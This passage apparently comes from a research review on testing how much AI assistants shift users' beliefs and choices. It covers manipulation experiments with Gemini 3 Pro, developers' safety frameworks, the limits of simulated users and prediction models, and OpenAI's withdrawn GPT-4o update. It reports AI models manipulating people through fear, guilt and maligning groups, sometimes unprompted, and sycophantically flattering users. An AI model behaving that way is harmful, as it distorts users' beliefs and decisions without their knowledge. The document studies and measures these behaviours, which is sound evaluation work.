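| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Policy: donated part of their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: staked their extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: paid for a trial of a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

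Both versions of the model changed beliefs about policy and finance more than the cards did. The results for money were weaker, with a clear difference only in the finance experiment. Participants there could stake their bonus on whichever division they had chosen, even if they had ignored the model's advice, so the amount they staked may reflect how confident they felt after the conversation more than whether the model had steered them.

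Asking participants for their impressions would not have revealed that the AI had been instructed to manipulate them. In the policy experiments, people rated the version told to use manipulative techniques 3.5 out of 5 for being balanced and objective, and the version given only a goal 3.7.

### Whether manipulative cues predict change

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. These included appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering and maligning", which means attributing bad qualities to a group of people or unfairly blaming them. The model found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the version with techniques and 8.8% of replies from the version with only a goal.

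These rates are per reply, and everyone had at least five rounds of conversation. If cues appeared independently in each of five replies, the share of conversations with at least one would be:

with only a goal: 1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ = 37%

with a goal and techniques: 1 − (1 − 0.303)⁵ = 84%

The real shares would be lower if cues cluster in certain conversations, and higher if people talk for longer. Either way, a model with a goal to pursue can use manipulative cues with many people without being told to.

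The version with techniques used cues more than three times as often, but it had no clearly greater effect on any of the four policy outcomes (two belief measures, petitions and donations). It flipped 49% of opponents, compared with 46% for the other version. The counts are compatible with a change of anywhere from about −3 to +10 percentage points, so the extra cues may have helped somewhat, but a developer who expected influence to triple along with the cues would have greatly overestimated it.

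This evidence comes only from policy conversations, because the researchers had validated their checker only on those. In the health experiments, the share of people who flipped rose from 41% to 55% with the techniques. In both health and finance, the techniques also had clear effects on strengthened beliefs. Nobody counted the cues in the health or finance conversations. Only one of the two versions had instructions not to deceive, so the techniques were not the only difference between them.

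Akbulut and colleagues then examined which cues in individual conversations were associated with users moving towards the model's position. Users were less likely to do so when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had maligned a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user.

One explanation for the negative correlations is that heavy-handed appeals put people off. Another is that resistance led to the appeals, because the model tried fear and guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. The researchers describe these correlations as exploratory and didn't correct them for the number of tests they ran. By the usual standard, about one test in 20 gives a significant result when there is no real effect. A developer therefore shouldn't conclude that frightening users is harmless or that maligning is the technique to remove first.

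The checker's errors may have weakened the correlations. It matched experts' labels 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged. Experts who reviewed some of the hard cases agreed with the checker slightly more than chance, and with the ordinary people no more than chance. If a checker often mislabels replies, its counts will predict people's reactions poorly even if real manipulation has a strong effect. Counting cues this way predicted reactions poorly in this study, but a better measure of manipulation might predict them more accurately.

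### Comparing two models

Developers more often need to compare a new model with the previous one. Google DeepMind did this before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, in a smaller study with 610 participants. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to manipulate and when just helping a simulated user decide. Both models influenced people more than cards did on most measures, but neither was clearly more influential than the other. A developer who relied on cues alone would have predicted an increase in influence that the human experiment didn't detect.

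The experiment could easily have missed a small increase, though. Testers can estimate how many people they need in each group to detect a difference between two percentages, written here as proportions p₁ and p₂:

people per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 7.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance. A developer needs about 390 people per group to tell a model that flips 46% of opponents from one that flips 56%, and about 4,300 per group to tell 46% from 49%. Only about half of participants start on the opposite side, so the developer would have to recruit roughly twice as many. It would also have to repeat the experiment for each subject and country. Few companies would do this for every update, so a reliable, cheap test would be very valuable.

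Akbulut and colleagues also tried simulated users, telling the model that played them how expert and how resistant each user was. Manipulative cues were about twice as common as in conversations with people, at 64.5% for the version given techniques and 22.3% for the version given only a goal. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. A developer who treated the simulated rates as forecasts would have overestimated how much manipulation real people encountered, although the simulation ranked the two versions correctly.

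In a third version, the researchers just told the model to help the simulated user reach a decision, and cues appeared in 1.9% of replies. This is the closest the study comes to ordinary advice, but everyone who used the chatbot in the human experiments used a model with a covert goal. The results therefore show what someone could do by misusing Gemini 3 Pro, not how its ordinary answers change people's beliefs.

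### Whether results carry over to other subjects and countries

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test on one subject doesn't predict results on another. Compared with the cards, the version with techniques raised the odds of strengthening a belief most in finance (odds ratio 4.76) and hardly at all in health (1.04). But it strengthened beliefs less often in finance (49%) than in health (59%). The odds ratios differ so much because the cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs in finance and 58% in health.

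The model may also have behaved differently across topics. Participants in the health experiments found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable, and the researchers suspect that its safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. A developer therefore can't conclude from a reassuring result on health that the model has little influence over people's investments. It also can't tell how much of the difference came from the topic without comparable control materials.

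The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Participants in India were more likely than those in Britain and the United States to take real actions, such as donating, after the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A developer that tested only beliefs, or only one country, would have missed this. But the comparisons between countries included people who had only read cards, so the model's advantage over the cards may have been the same everywhere. Participants also discussed different policies in each country, with farm subsidies in India and taxes on private schools in Britain.

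### What companies have committed to test

Companies that test for manipulation before release mostly do so to rule out severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and thereby cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

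An assistant could influence millions of purchases without coming near this threshold, so a result below it doesn't mean that a model's advice has little effect on people. Google DeepMind says that its other safety practices cover less severe risks.

The framework requires a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another only if they have meaningful new capabilities or better performance that could undermine the earlier conclusion. The company decides this by looking at features such as a model's size and its scores on general ability tests. This approach could miss an update that changes how the assistant talks to people, such as the one that made GPT-4o more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own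 judgment, with little outside accountability.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) likewise lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities that the company assesses, alongside cyberattacks and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The revised policy tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing ones, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of covert influence campaigns.

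Persuasion seems to fit the last condition worst, because a campaign to change opinions takes time and its opponents can respond. Google DeepMind makes a similar point, but uses it to argue against very costly security measures rather than to drop the category. OpenAI's reasoning is coherent for a policy about catastrophes, but it leaves open how much ordinary ChatGPT answers affect people. Rules against political misuse wouldn't reveal that effect.

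In 2024, Anthropic tested persuasion by having people rate claims before and after reading arguments by Claude models or human writers. Its more recent system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, put more weight on the model's behaviour. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, covers sycophancy and the encouragement of users' delusions, partly through simulated conversations that another model scores. Anthropic has also published a test of political even-handedness that compares Claude's answers to paired requests from opposing sides. Such tests can show that a new model flatters users less than the previous one, but they can't measure the effect on people's decisions, which most of the experts in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey predicted wrongly.

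In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than these voluntary policies. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is optional, but signatories that make the most capable models must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, as well as the risks of cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The manipulation the Code covers is strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, especially over several rounds of conversation and when people can't easily detect the influence.

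As Akbulut and colleagues note, this definition depends mainly on harmful outcomes, which developers can't ethically cause in an experiment. Researchers have to use small stakes, such as a $3 bonus, and judge from the results whether larger harms are likely. Under the Code, evaluations should meet the state of the art and suit the risk. Its examples include question sets, simulations and studies with people. It doesn't require any of these for manipulation, so a developer could rely on simulated users if it can justify that choice to the EU's AI Office.

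## Whether simulated users and prediction models can stand in for people

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a customer. To test the laptop assistant, the retailer might describe a 20-year-old student who has $1,500 to spend, takes notes in long lectures and distrusts sales talk. The model receives this description and the conversation so far, and writes the student's next message. The assistant answers, and the two models take turns until the chat ends. The tester can then ask the simulated student to rate "I would accept a duller screen in return for longer battery life" from 0 to 100, as a human participant would. A prediction model instead reads a conversation between a real person and an assistant and forecasts how much that person's rating will change.

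Simulated users appeal to developers mainly because they cost less than real ones. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two assistants might otherwise take thousands of people. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) give other reasons in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*. People with rare jobs or illnesses are hard to recruit, real people differ in many ways at once, and an unproven product can annoy existing customers. In one of their twelve studies for companies, they gave each of 50 simulated drivers a twin who differed only in whether they volunteered their travel preferences or waited for the car's assistant to ask. No recruiter could find 50 such pairs of real people. When cancelling a stop, the assistant more often satisfied the preferences of the drivers who volunteered them, by 18 to 44 percentage points depending on which model simulated the drivers.

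Zhu and colleagues present such results as directions for human testing. One of their checks supports this caution, because a result reversed when the prompt changed. They asked simulated clients about changes to a contract. When the prompt described the clients in detail, acceptance was 17 points higher for a contract that revised both payment and liability terms than for one that revised only liability. Without the descriptions, it was 16 points lower. Other parts of the prompt also changed, so the descriptions may not explain the whole reversal. Three models agreed on the result with descriptions, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

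### Realistic talk and realistic response

A shift is a difference between two situations, so to forecast one, simulated students' choices have to change as real students' choices would when the assistant changes. Simulated students can write messages with the same length, tone and typing errors as real students' messages, and can choose Laptop B about as often, but neither similarity is enough for the forecast.

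Suppose the retailer tests an old and a new assistant with real students and with two simulators. The figures are invented.

| | Chose Laptop B, old assistant | Chose Laptop B, new assistant | Average | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 30% | 46% | 38% | +16 |
| Simulator A | 38% | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| Simulator B | 60% | 76% | 68% | +16 |

Simulator A gets the average right, but it would lead the retailer to conclude that the new assistant changes nothing. Simulator B greatly overstates how much students want Laptop B, but by the same amount each time, so the error cancels when the retailer subtracts one result from the other.

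Testers often check averages because they can do so without running an experiment. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) examined whether this check is informative. It used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries that compared 11 ways of changing attitudes to climate change with a control group. Three small models received each participant's profile and predicted that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to act.

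The models' predictions missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points out of 100, about as good as ordinary regression, a standard statistical method, which missed by 23 to 24. But their estimates of how much each intervention changed people were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for regression. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to human answers from the experiment. Still, an error of 9 points is nearly as large as many persuasive effects that researchers have measured in political conversations.

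Across countries, the realism of the simulated answers was barely correlated with the accuracy of the estimated effects (0.10). Li and Ji also looked for the prompt that best reproduced the control group's answers, as a careful developer might. The best prompt, which showed the model examples of how similar people had answered, made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of climate action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

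One cause seems to be that the models predicted people's actions from their beliefs. Among real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly related to action (a correlation of 0.11). Among one model's simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with another prompt. If the same happens in shopping, a simulator that correctly forecasts a change in students' opinions of Laptop B could still overestimate how many will buy it.

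Li and Ji found no consistent link between realism and accuracy in two further experiments with 20,785 people. All of this evidence concerns fixed interventions rather than conversations. Newer models may make smaller errors, but a developer would have to compare forecast effects with real ones to find out.

### When the two groups contain different people

Random assignment keeps groups of real people comparable, but it can fail to do this with simulated users. Each simulated user begins as a short description, and the model fills in the rest as it writes. Lin, Yun and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) that the treatment being tested can affect what the model fills in.

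Suppose students who commute choose Laptop B 70% of the time and students who live on campus choose it 30% of the time, whichever assistant they use. The description doesn't specify where the student lives. One assistant happens to mention train journeys, and the model then writes as a commuter in 65% of conversations. With the other assistant, it does so in 40%. The share choosing Laptop B is:

with train journeys: 0.65 × 70% + 0.35 × 30% = 56%

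without train journeys: 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 30% = 46%

The retailer sees a 10-point effect although neither assistant changed any student's choice. Running more simulated conversations would only make the estimate of this false effect more precise.

Lin and colleagues suggest a check called a negative control, in which the tester also asks a question whose answer the assistant can't have affected, such as where the student lived last year. If the answers differ between the groups by more than chance would explain, the groups contain different people. They found such differences in simulated surveys and in longer conversations. Specifying the relevant characteristics in the description made the differences much smaller, but the tester has to know which characteristics are relevant. They recommend treating a simulated experiment as observational by default, like a comparison of people who chose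 which assistant to use.

### How simulated users take disagreement

An assistant that becomes less sycophantic will contradict people more often, so a developer needs to know how users react when that happens. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied this using WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Huang selected moments when the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a user's claim, then gave several models the conversation up to that point and had them write the user's next message. Another model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back, for instance by doubting the assistant or insisting on the original claim.

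| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

The table's figures for real users come from the 1,777 conversations in which Huang compared them with Luna. The Claude models wrote messages for only about 200 conversations, but the difference among the real users in those was also about 12 points. Opus and Sonnet pushed back far too often, like Simulator B in the laptop example, but their reactions to disagreement were reasonably close to those of real users. Luna's overall rate of pushback was closer to that of real users, but it didn't reproduce their reaction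 to disagreement.

Luna's pushback depended much more than real users' did on whether the assistant seemed to be right. When the assistant endorsed a claim, Luna objected 16% of the time if a model judged the claim correct and 58% if the model judged it incorrect. Real users objected 7% and 12% of the time. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

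The difference matters for tests of sycophancy, which check whether an assistant gives in when a user objects. A simulated user like Luna objects mainly when the assistant is wrong and should give in, so the test would contain too few cases where a mistaken user insists.

When challenged, Luna also often replied that the assistant had misread the request. About half of these replies seemed to be another way of insisting, and counting them as pushback would remove up to roughly half of the shortfall. Giving Luna examples of real users' replies made its overall rate more realistic but didn't make it respond to disagreement. Telling it to use only what the user had shown they knew, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, did restore the difference. But that instruction describes the reaction being tested, so Luna may just have been following it.

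The challenges weren't randomly assigned, and the claims that assistants contradicted may differ in kind from those they didn't. Models did all the labelling, and the main judge was also one of the simulators. The results are good evidence that simulators differ from one another, but weaker evidence of exactly how closely the best ones match real people.

### Customers who lose interest

Real customers can also lose interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them paid. In the main test, Chen gave a Claude model the customer's profile and the real conversation up to a certain point, and had it write the parent's next message. Chen did this for 374 conversations. A model then rated the real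 and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

The simulated messages were too keen by an average of 0.40 steps for parents who didn't pay and 0.09 steps for parents who eventually paid. Simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5% of messages, compared with 25.1% for real ones, and seemed to be considering a purchase in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. One real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. Despite the small average error for buyers, simulated buyers also seemed to be considering a purchase more often than real ones (46.6% of messages, compared with 33.7%).

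When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, the average error across all users fell almost to zero. But the messages it wrote for non-buyers were still slightly too keen (+0.10), and those for buyers were now too reluctant (−0.19). Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to show disinterest but not which users should show it.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because even a perfect simulator would show a gap like this. Suppose that, after identical conversations, half of all parents write "Busy" and never pay, while the other half ask about the price and later pay. A simulator that writes each reply half the time matches parents as a whole exactly. Yet its replies will seem too keen when compared only with those of parents who didn't pay, and too reluctant when compared only with those of parents who did. The gap appears because real parents'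 replies partly reveal whether they will pay, while the simulator writes its replies without that information.

Chen's comparison of responses to the agent's previous action doesn't have this problem. After a neutral question, 3.5% of real parents and 4.7% of simulated ones were considering a purchase. After a sales pitch, the figures were 45.3% and 75.2%. A company that used this simulator to choose between a patient agent and a pushy one would overrate the pushy one. If it also trained the agent on simulated customers, it would reward pressure that works less well on real customers. The simulated figures come from the simulator without the extra instruction, and all the figures come from one service in one country.

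### Getting something done

Task success is easier to score than influence, so it offers a simpler test of simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that handles retail requests, such as returning an item, and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulated customer along with the assistant could mistake the effect of the new customer for an improvement in the assistant.

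The researchers then chose 18 tasks, three at each level of the assistant's success with simulated customers, from 0% to 100%. Its average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%, and with people in the United States it was 45.2%. These averages are close, but the success rates at each level differed by an average of 15.1 points. With people, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs. Each task had only five simulated runs, so chance probably put some tasks in the wrong level.

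The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the assistant also succeeded less often. Among adults under 35, it was 18.9 points in India and 13.0 for Standard American English speakers. A simulator that a developer has checked on one group of customers may therefore represent another group poorly.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found a similar problem with medical advice. In a randomised study, 1,298 people in Britain were given a description of a medical case and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever sources they normally would. When given the cases directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the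 control group. They often gave the model incomplete information or didn't pick out the right suggestion from its answer. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted this failure.

### Forecasting a shift from the conversation

Prediction models avoid some of these problems because a real person has already written the user's side. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test so far and introduces a dataset called PUPPET. Its 1,035 American and British participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. For most participants, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal that was either harmful (such as getting the person to put more money into risky investments) or meant to help. In some conversations, the model also drew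 on the person's profile. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers first had GPT-4o score every conversation with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had essentially no relationship with how much people's beliefs changed, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. This fits the results for Gemini 3 Pro in policy conversations, where tripling the rate of manipulative cues had no clear effect on beliefs. Shen and colleagues note that the detectors may still serve their intended purpose, since a developer can have good reasons to remove manipulative language even if it doesn't change beliefs.

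They then gave four models the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked for the final rating. The correlation between forecast and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Some of this correlation may come from the first rating alone, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up. Adding people's age, personality and other details made no consistent difference.

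A correlation shows how well forecasts separate people who moved a lot from people who moved little. It doesn't show whether the forecasts have the right size, as in this invented example with five students:

| Student | Actual shift (points) | Forecast shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −2 | 9 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 |
| Carla | 4 | 14 |
| Dev | 8 | 8 |
| Emma | 15 | 18 |
| Average | 5 | 11 |

The correlation is 0.73, much higher than any model achieved in PUPPET, and the forecast correctly identifies Emma as the most affected. But the retailer would conclude that its assistant moves people by 11 points on average, when it actually moves them by 5. A forecast of 5 for every student would get the average right but couldn't show which students were affected more than others. A developer needs a good ranking to find out who might be vulnerable, and an accurate average to decide whether an assistant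 has too much influence overall.

In PUPPET, GPT-4o's forecasts were on average 1.3 points too low, and Llama 3.1 70B's were 2.8 points too high. The effect size that Shen and colleagues report implies that the average shift was only about 3 points, partly because people moved in both directions. An overestimate of 2.8 points would therefore nearly double it.

Forecasts for individuals were much less accurate. The typical error, calculated so that large misses count more, was 20 to 22 points. Predicting the average shift for everyone would have given an error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual shifts. GPT-4o's error was roughly a tenth lower than that, and Llama's was barely lower. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because people don't give exactly the same rating twice even when nothing has changed their minds.

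Llama overestimated the shifts more when the assistant had a harmful goal, so its error would not cancel out when a developer compared two assistants with different goals. Forecasts also tended to be best for personalised assistants with a harmful goal and worst for personalised assistants with a helpful one. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious steering is easier to predict. If so, forecasts would be least reliable for ordinary assistants, whose influence is usually subtle.

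### Where simulators have done well

Simulators do better when a developer only wants to know which of several assistants people will prefer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a model without knowing which was which. One was generic, and one received information about the person in its prompt. The researchers had trained the other two on the earlier ratings, one on pooled ratings and one on ratings matched to each individual. GPT-4o then simulated every participant in the same experiment.

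The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking, in which people preferred the versions trained on ratings, and that would have been enough to choose a version. They were far worse at predicting what a particular person would prefer, even allowing for people's inconsistency with their own earlier judgments. They also raised different topics, resembled one another more than real people do, and were more easily swayed by where an answer appeared on the screen. Kirk and colleagues measured what people liked, not how their beliefs changed. The preferred versions were also more sycophantic, so a developer who relied on the preferences of simulated or real users might be selecting for flattery.

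*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated people in persuasive conversations. Five people wrote profiles of themselves and debated a model in 50 conversations. The same model then debated simulated versions of them. Another model rated, on a nine-point scale, how well the persuasion seemed to have worked. The average was 4.94 with the real people and 4.77 with the simulated ones, and scores for matching conversations correlated at about 0.45.

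These results are encouraging, but nobody asked the five people whether they had changed their minds. The scoring model does seem able to recognise success. It gave high scores to Reddit debates in which the original poster had publicly credited someone with changing their view, and separated these from other debates very well. When a simulated poster wrote the last message instead, the scores were a much weaker guide to what had really happened. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful debate, the successful one would score higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without a profile of the poster, the figure was about 61%. The human comparison also used only one persuader, so it can't show whether simulated users would correctly identify the more persuasive of two persuaders.

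A more ambitious approach is to give the simulated person beliefs that the tester can inspect. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, began by measuring how beliefs move during a conversation. They analysed 255 conversations, most with GPT-5 arguing against the person's view. In one part of the study, 84 participants rated a statement after every message, and they split into two groups that an average would have hidden. In one group, 44 people barely moved and finished about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position. The other 40 made a large early jump, then moved partway back, and finished about 44 points closer.

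The simulator stores a small network of beliefs. For the statement "social media are making people stupid", one linked belief might be that short videos reduce people's attention span. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate claims and identifies the beliefs each claim is relevant to. A formula then raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs, giving more weight to the kinds of argument the simulated person responds to, such as logic or emotion. The change spreads through the network to the main statement, and the language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

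A model that judged how human the conversations seemed gave this simulator 81 out of 100, real people 80 and an ordinary simulated user 65. Those scores measure plausibility. A closer test compared the simulators' final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions. The average errors were 0.143 for the belief network and 0.145 for the ordinary simulated user, where 1 is the full length of the scale. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot result because the gap is so small. Using another real person as the forecast gave a larger error, 0.151. This doesn't show that the simulators were more humanlike than real people, because a guess near the average is usually closer to a given person than another individual is.

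The belief network's advantage was clearest when the persuader had no arguments. Moore and colleagues wrote a program that just repeated that the statement was true or false. Compared with GPT-5, it moved the ordinary simulated user about 8 points more and the belief network 7 points less. In one case, the ordinary user's agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from 3% to 92%, although GPT-5 had barely changed it. Among six persuaders, the program ranked second with the ordinary simulated user and last with the belief network. Nobody tested the program on people, but they seem very unlikely to find it more persuasive than most leading models.

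Prediction models can also work well after learning from enough human data. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model that made conversations with real participants more persuasive by choosing among possible replies. This is better evidence than a realistic transcript because the researchers tested the predictions in a randomized experiment with people. But it doesn't show that the reward model could forecast a new assistant's total effect.

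### What a simulator should have to pass

The most direct test is to forecast the difference between assistants before people use them, then run the experiment. A developer that has already tested several updates with people can start with those, provided the simulator hasn't learned from the results. Suppose four past updates changed the assistant's influence by these amounts:

| Update | Measured change in influence (points) | Forecast (points) | Error of the forecast (points) |
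|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +5 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| 3 | +6 | +7 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | +3 | 3 |

The average error is 2 points, only slightly better than the 2.5 the developer would get by forecasting "no change" every time. The forecasts are also 2 points too high on average. Subtracting 2 from each would cut the average error to 0.5, but the developer chose that correction using the measured changes, so the developer needs new updates to test it. In practice, four updates would be too few, and the measured changes would have errors of their own.

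A simulator's answers should also stay the same when people's would. Its ratings shouldn't jump because an assistant repeats itself, and its answers to negative control questions shouldn't depend on which assistant it talked to. The developer should check separately how well the simulator forecasts the effect on people who resist or leave, and on groups who write differently from the people in the original test. If the forecast includes purchases, the comparison has to include real purchases, because a simulator that predicts opinions well can still be wrong about what people do.

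None of the simulators described here has passed all of these tests for shifts in belief or choice. They can still help a developer find conversations worth examining and decide which versions to test with people first, as they did when they correctly ranked the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro by manipulative cues. But a simulator could wrongly predict that a sycophantic assistant will push people's choices further apart, as most of the experts in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey did.

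## Why live conversation cannot be tested exhaustively

Even a perfect simulator could run only a tiny fraction of the conversations that people might have with an assistant. The student can bring up the price, the weight or her lectures in any order, and each message affects what the assistant writes next. Suppose that at every turn she could send any of 20 messages that differ enough to change the advice. Over ten turns, the number of possible conversations is:

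20¹⁰ = 10,240,000,000,000, or about 10 trillion

If each turn of a ten-turn conversation could contain any of 20 different messages, a computer running 1,000 conversations a second would need about 325 years to run every possible conversation once. An eleventh turn would multiply that time by 20. The figure of 20 is invented, and many of these conversations would end in the same advice. But even 5 possible messages per turn would give nearly 10 million conversations, far more than anyone could test with people.

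### How many people a test needs

Experiments with people become too expensive long before that. Say a developer wants to detect a shift of 3 points on a 100-point scale, and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. It needs:

people per group = 2 × 7.84 × (25 ÷ 3)² ≈ 1,090

The number 7.84 has the same meaning as in the earlier formula for percentages. Results from one subject or country don't reliably carry over to another, so the developer might test ten subjects in each of five countries. With a treated group and a control group in each of these 50 contexts, it needs:

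1,090 × 2 × 50 = 109,000 people

Asking for a rating before the conversation can reduce this number. If people's first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first ratings cuts the number by 64% (0.8² = 0.64), to about 39,000. But even if the assistant had no effect anywhere, 50 comparisons would produce false alarms in two or three contexts on average.

### What a clean test rules out

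An average can also hide a severe effect on a few people. Imagine that the retailer's testers read 3,000 independent conversations, looking for cases in which the assistant frightened a customer into buying, and find none. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this clean result would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 5%

At the usual 95% confidence level, the testers can therefore rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000, but not lower ones. In 100 million conversations, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100,000 frightened customers, and the testers can't tell from this test whether the true number is that high or zero.

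If a behaviour never appears in a test, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives an approximate upper limit on its true rate, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same rule to 100,000 conversations, where a behaviour must have a true rate of about 0.003% for testers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In the Claude conversations described earlier, about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort the user's actions. A random sample of 3,000 would contain no such case about 61% of the time.

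The calculation assumes that the testers recognise every case they read and that the conversations are independent. If they ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, they would learn a lot about those 30 situations but very little about any others.

### Why a sample might be enough

A developer could fairly reply that nobody needs to test every path, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size, not on how many possibilities it was drawn from. Pollsters can estimate how a country will vote by asking about a thousand people. If the retailer picks 3,000 real conversations at random, common and unusual paths will appear in roughly the right proportions, and the limit of 1 in 1,000 will hold whether there are 10 million possible conversations or 10 trillion.

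This reply works well for averages and common problems. It doesn't help much with very rare problems, or with people who deliberately search for conversations in which an assistant misbehaves. It also assumes that future conversations will resemble the sample, and there are several reasons they might not.

One reason live conversation can't be tested exhaustively is that other companies write many of the system prompts. A developer that sells access to its model can't test in advance the instructions that a shop will write next month. Such instructions can greatly affect what a model recommends. Models that often ignored a mild hint to favour sponsored flights promoted sponsored books very effectively when told to.

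Many assistants also use details from past chats. The student's assistant might have a record that she felt lonely in March and argued with her flatmate in April, but a test prompt written for an anonymous user would leave this out. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

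The users and their reasons for asking change too. Suppose an assistant shifts people's views by 1 point when they ask about products and by 8 points when they ask about personal problems. If personal problems grow from 10% to 40% of conversations, the average shift more than doubles, although the model is the same:

before: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 points

after: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.8 points

After release, both the model and the way people use it change. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, the company also released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, so a test of the original version would soon have been out of date.

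Finally, users adapt to the assistant in ways that an experiment with people who have just started using it can't show. A student who regrets buying Laptop B may check the next recommendation against reviews, while one who loves it may stop checking. Others learn how to phrase a question to get the answer they want.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had checked it in several ways before release.

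| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Results generally looked good |
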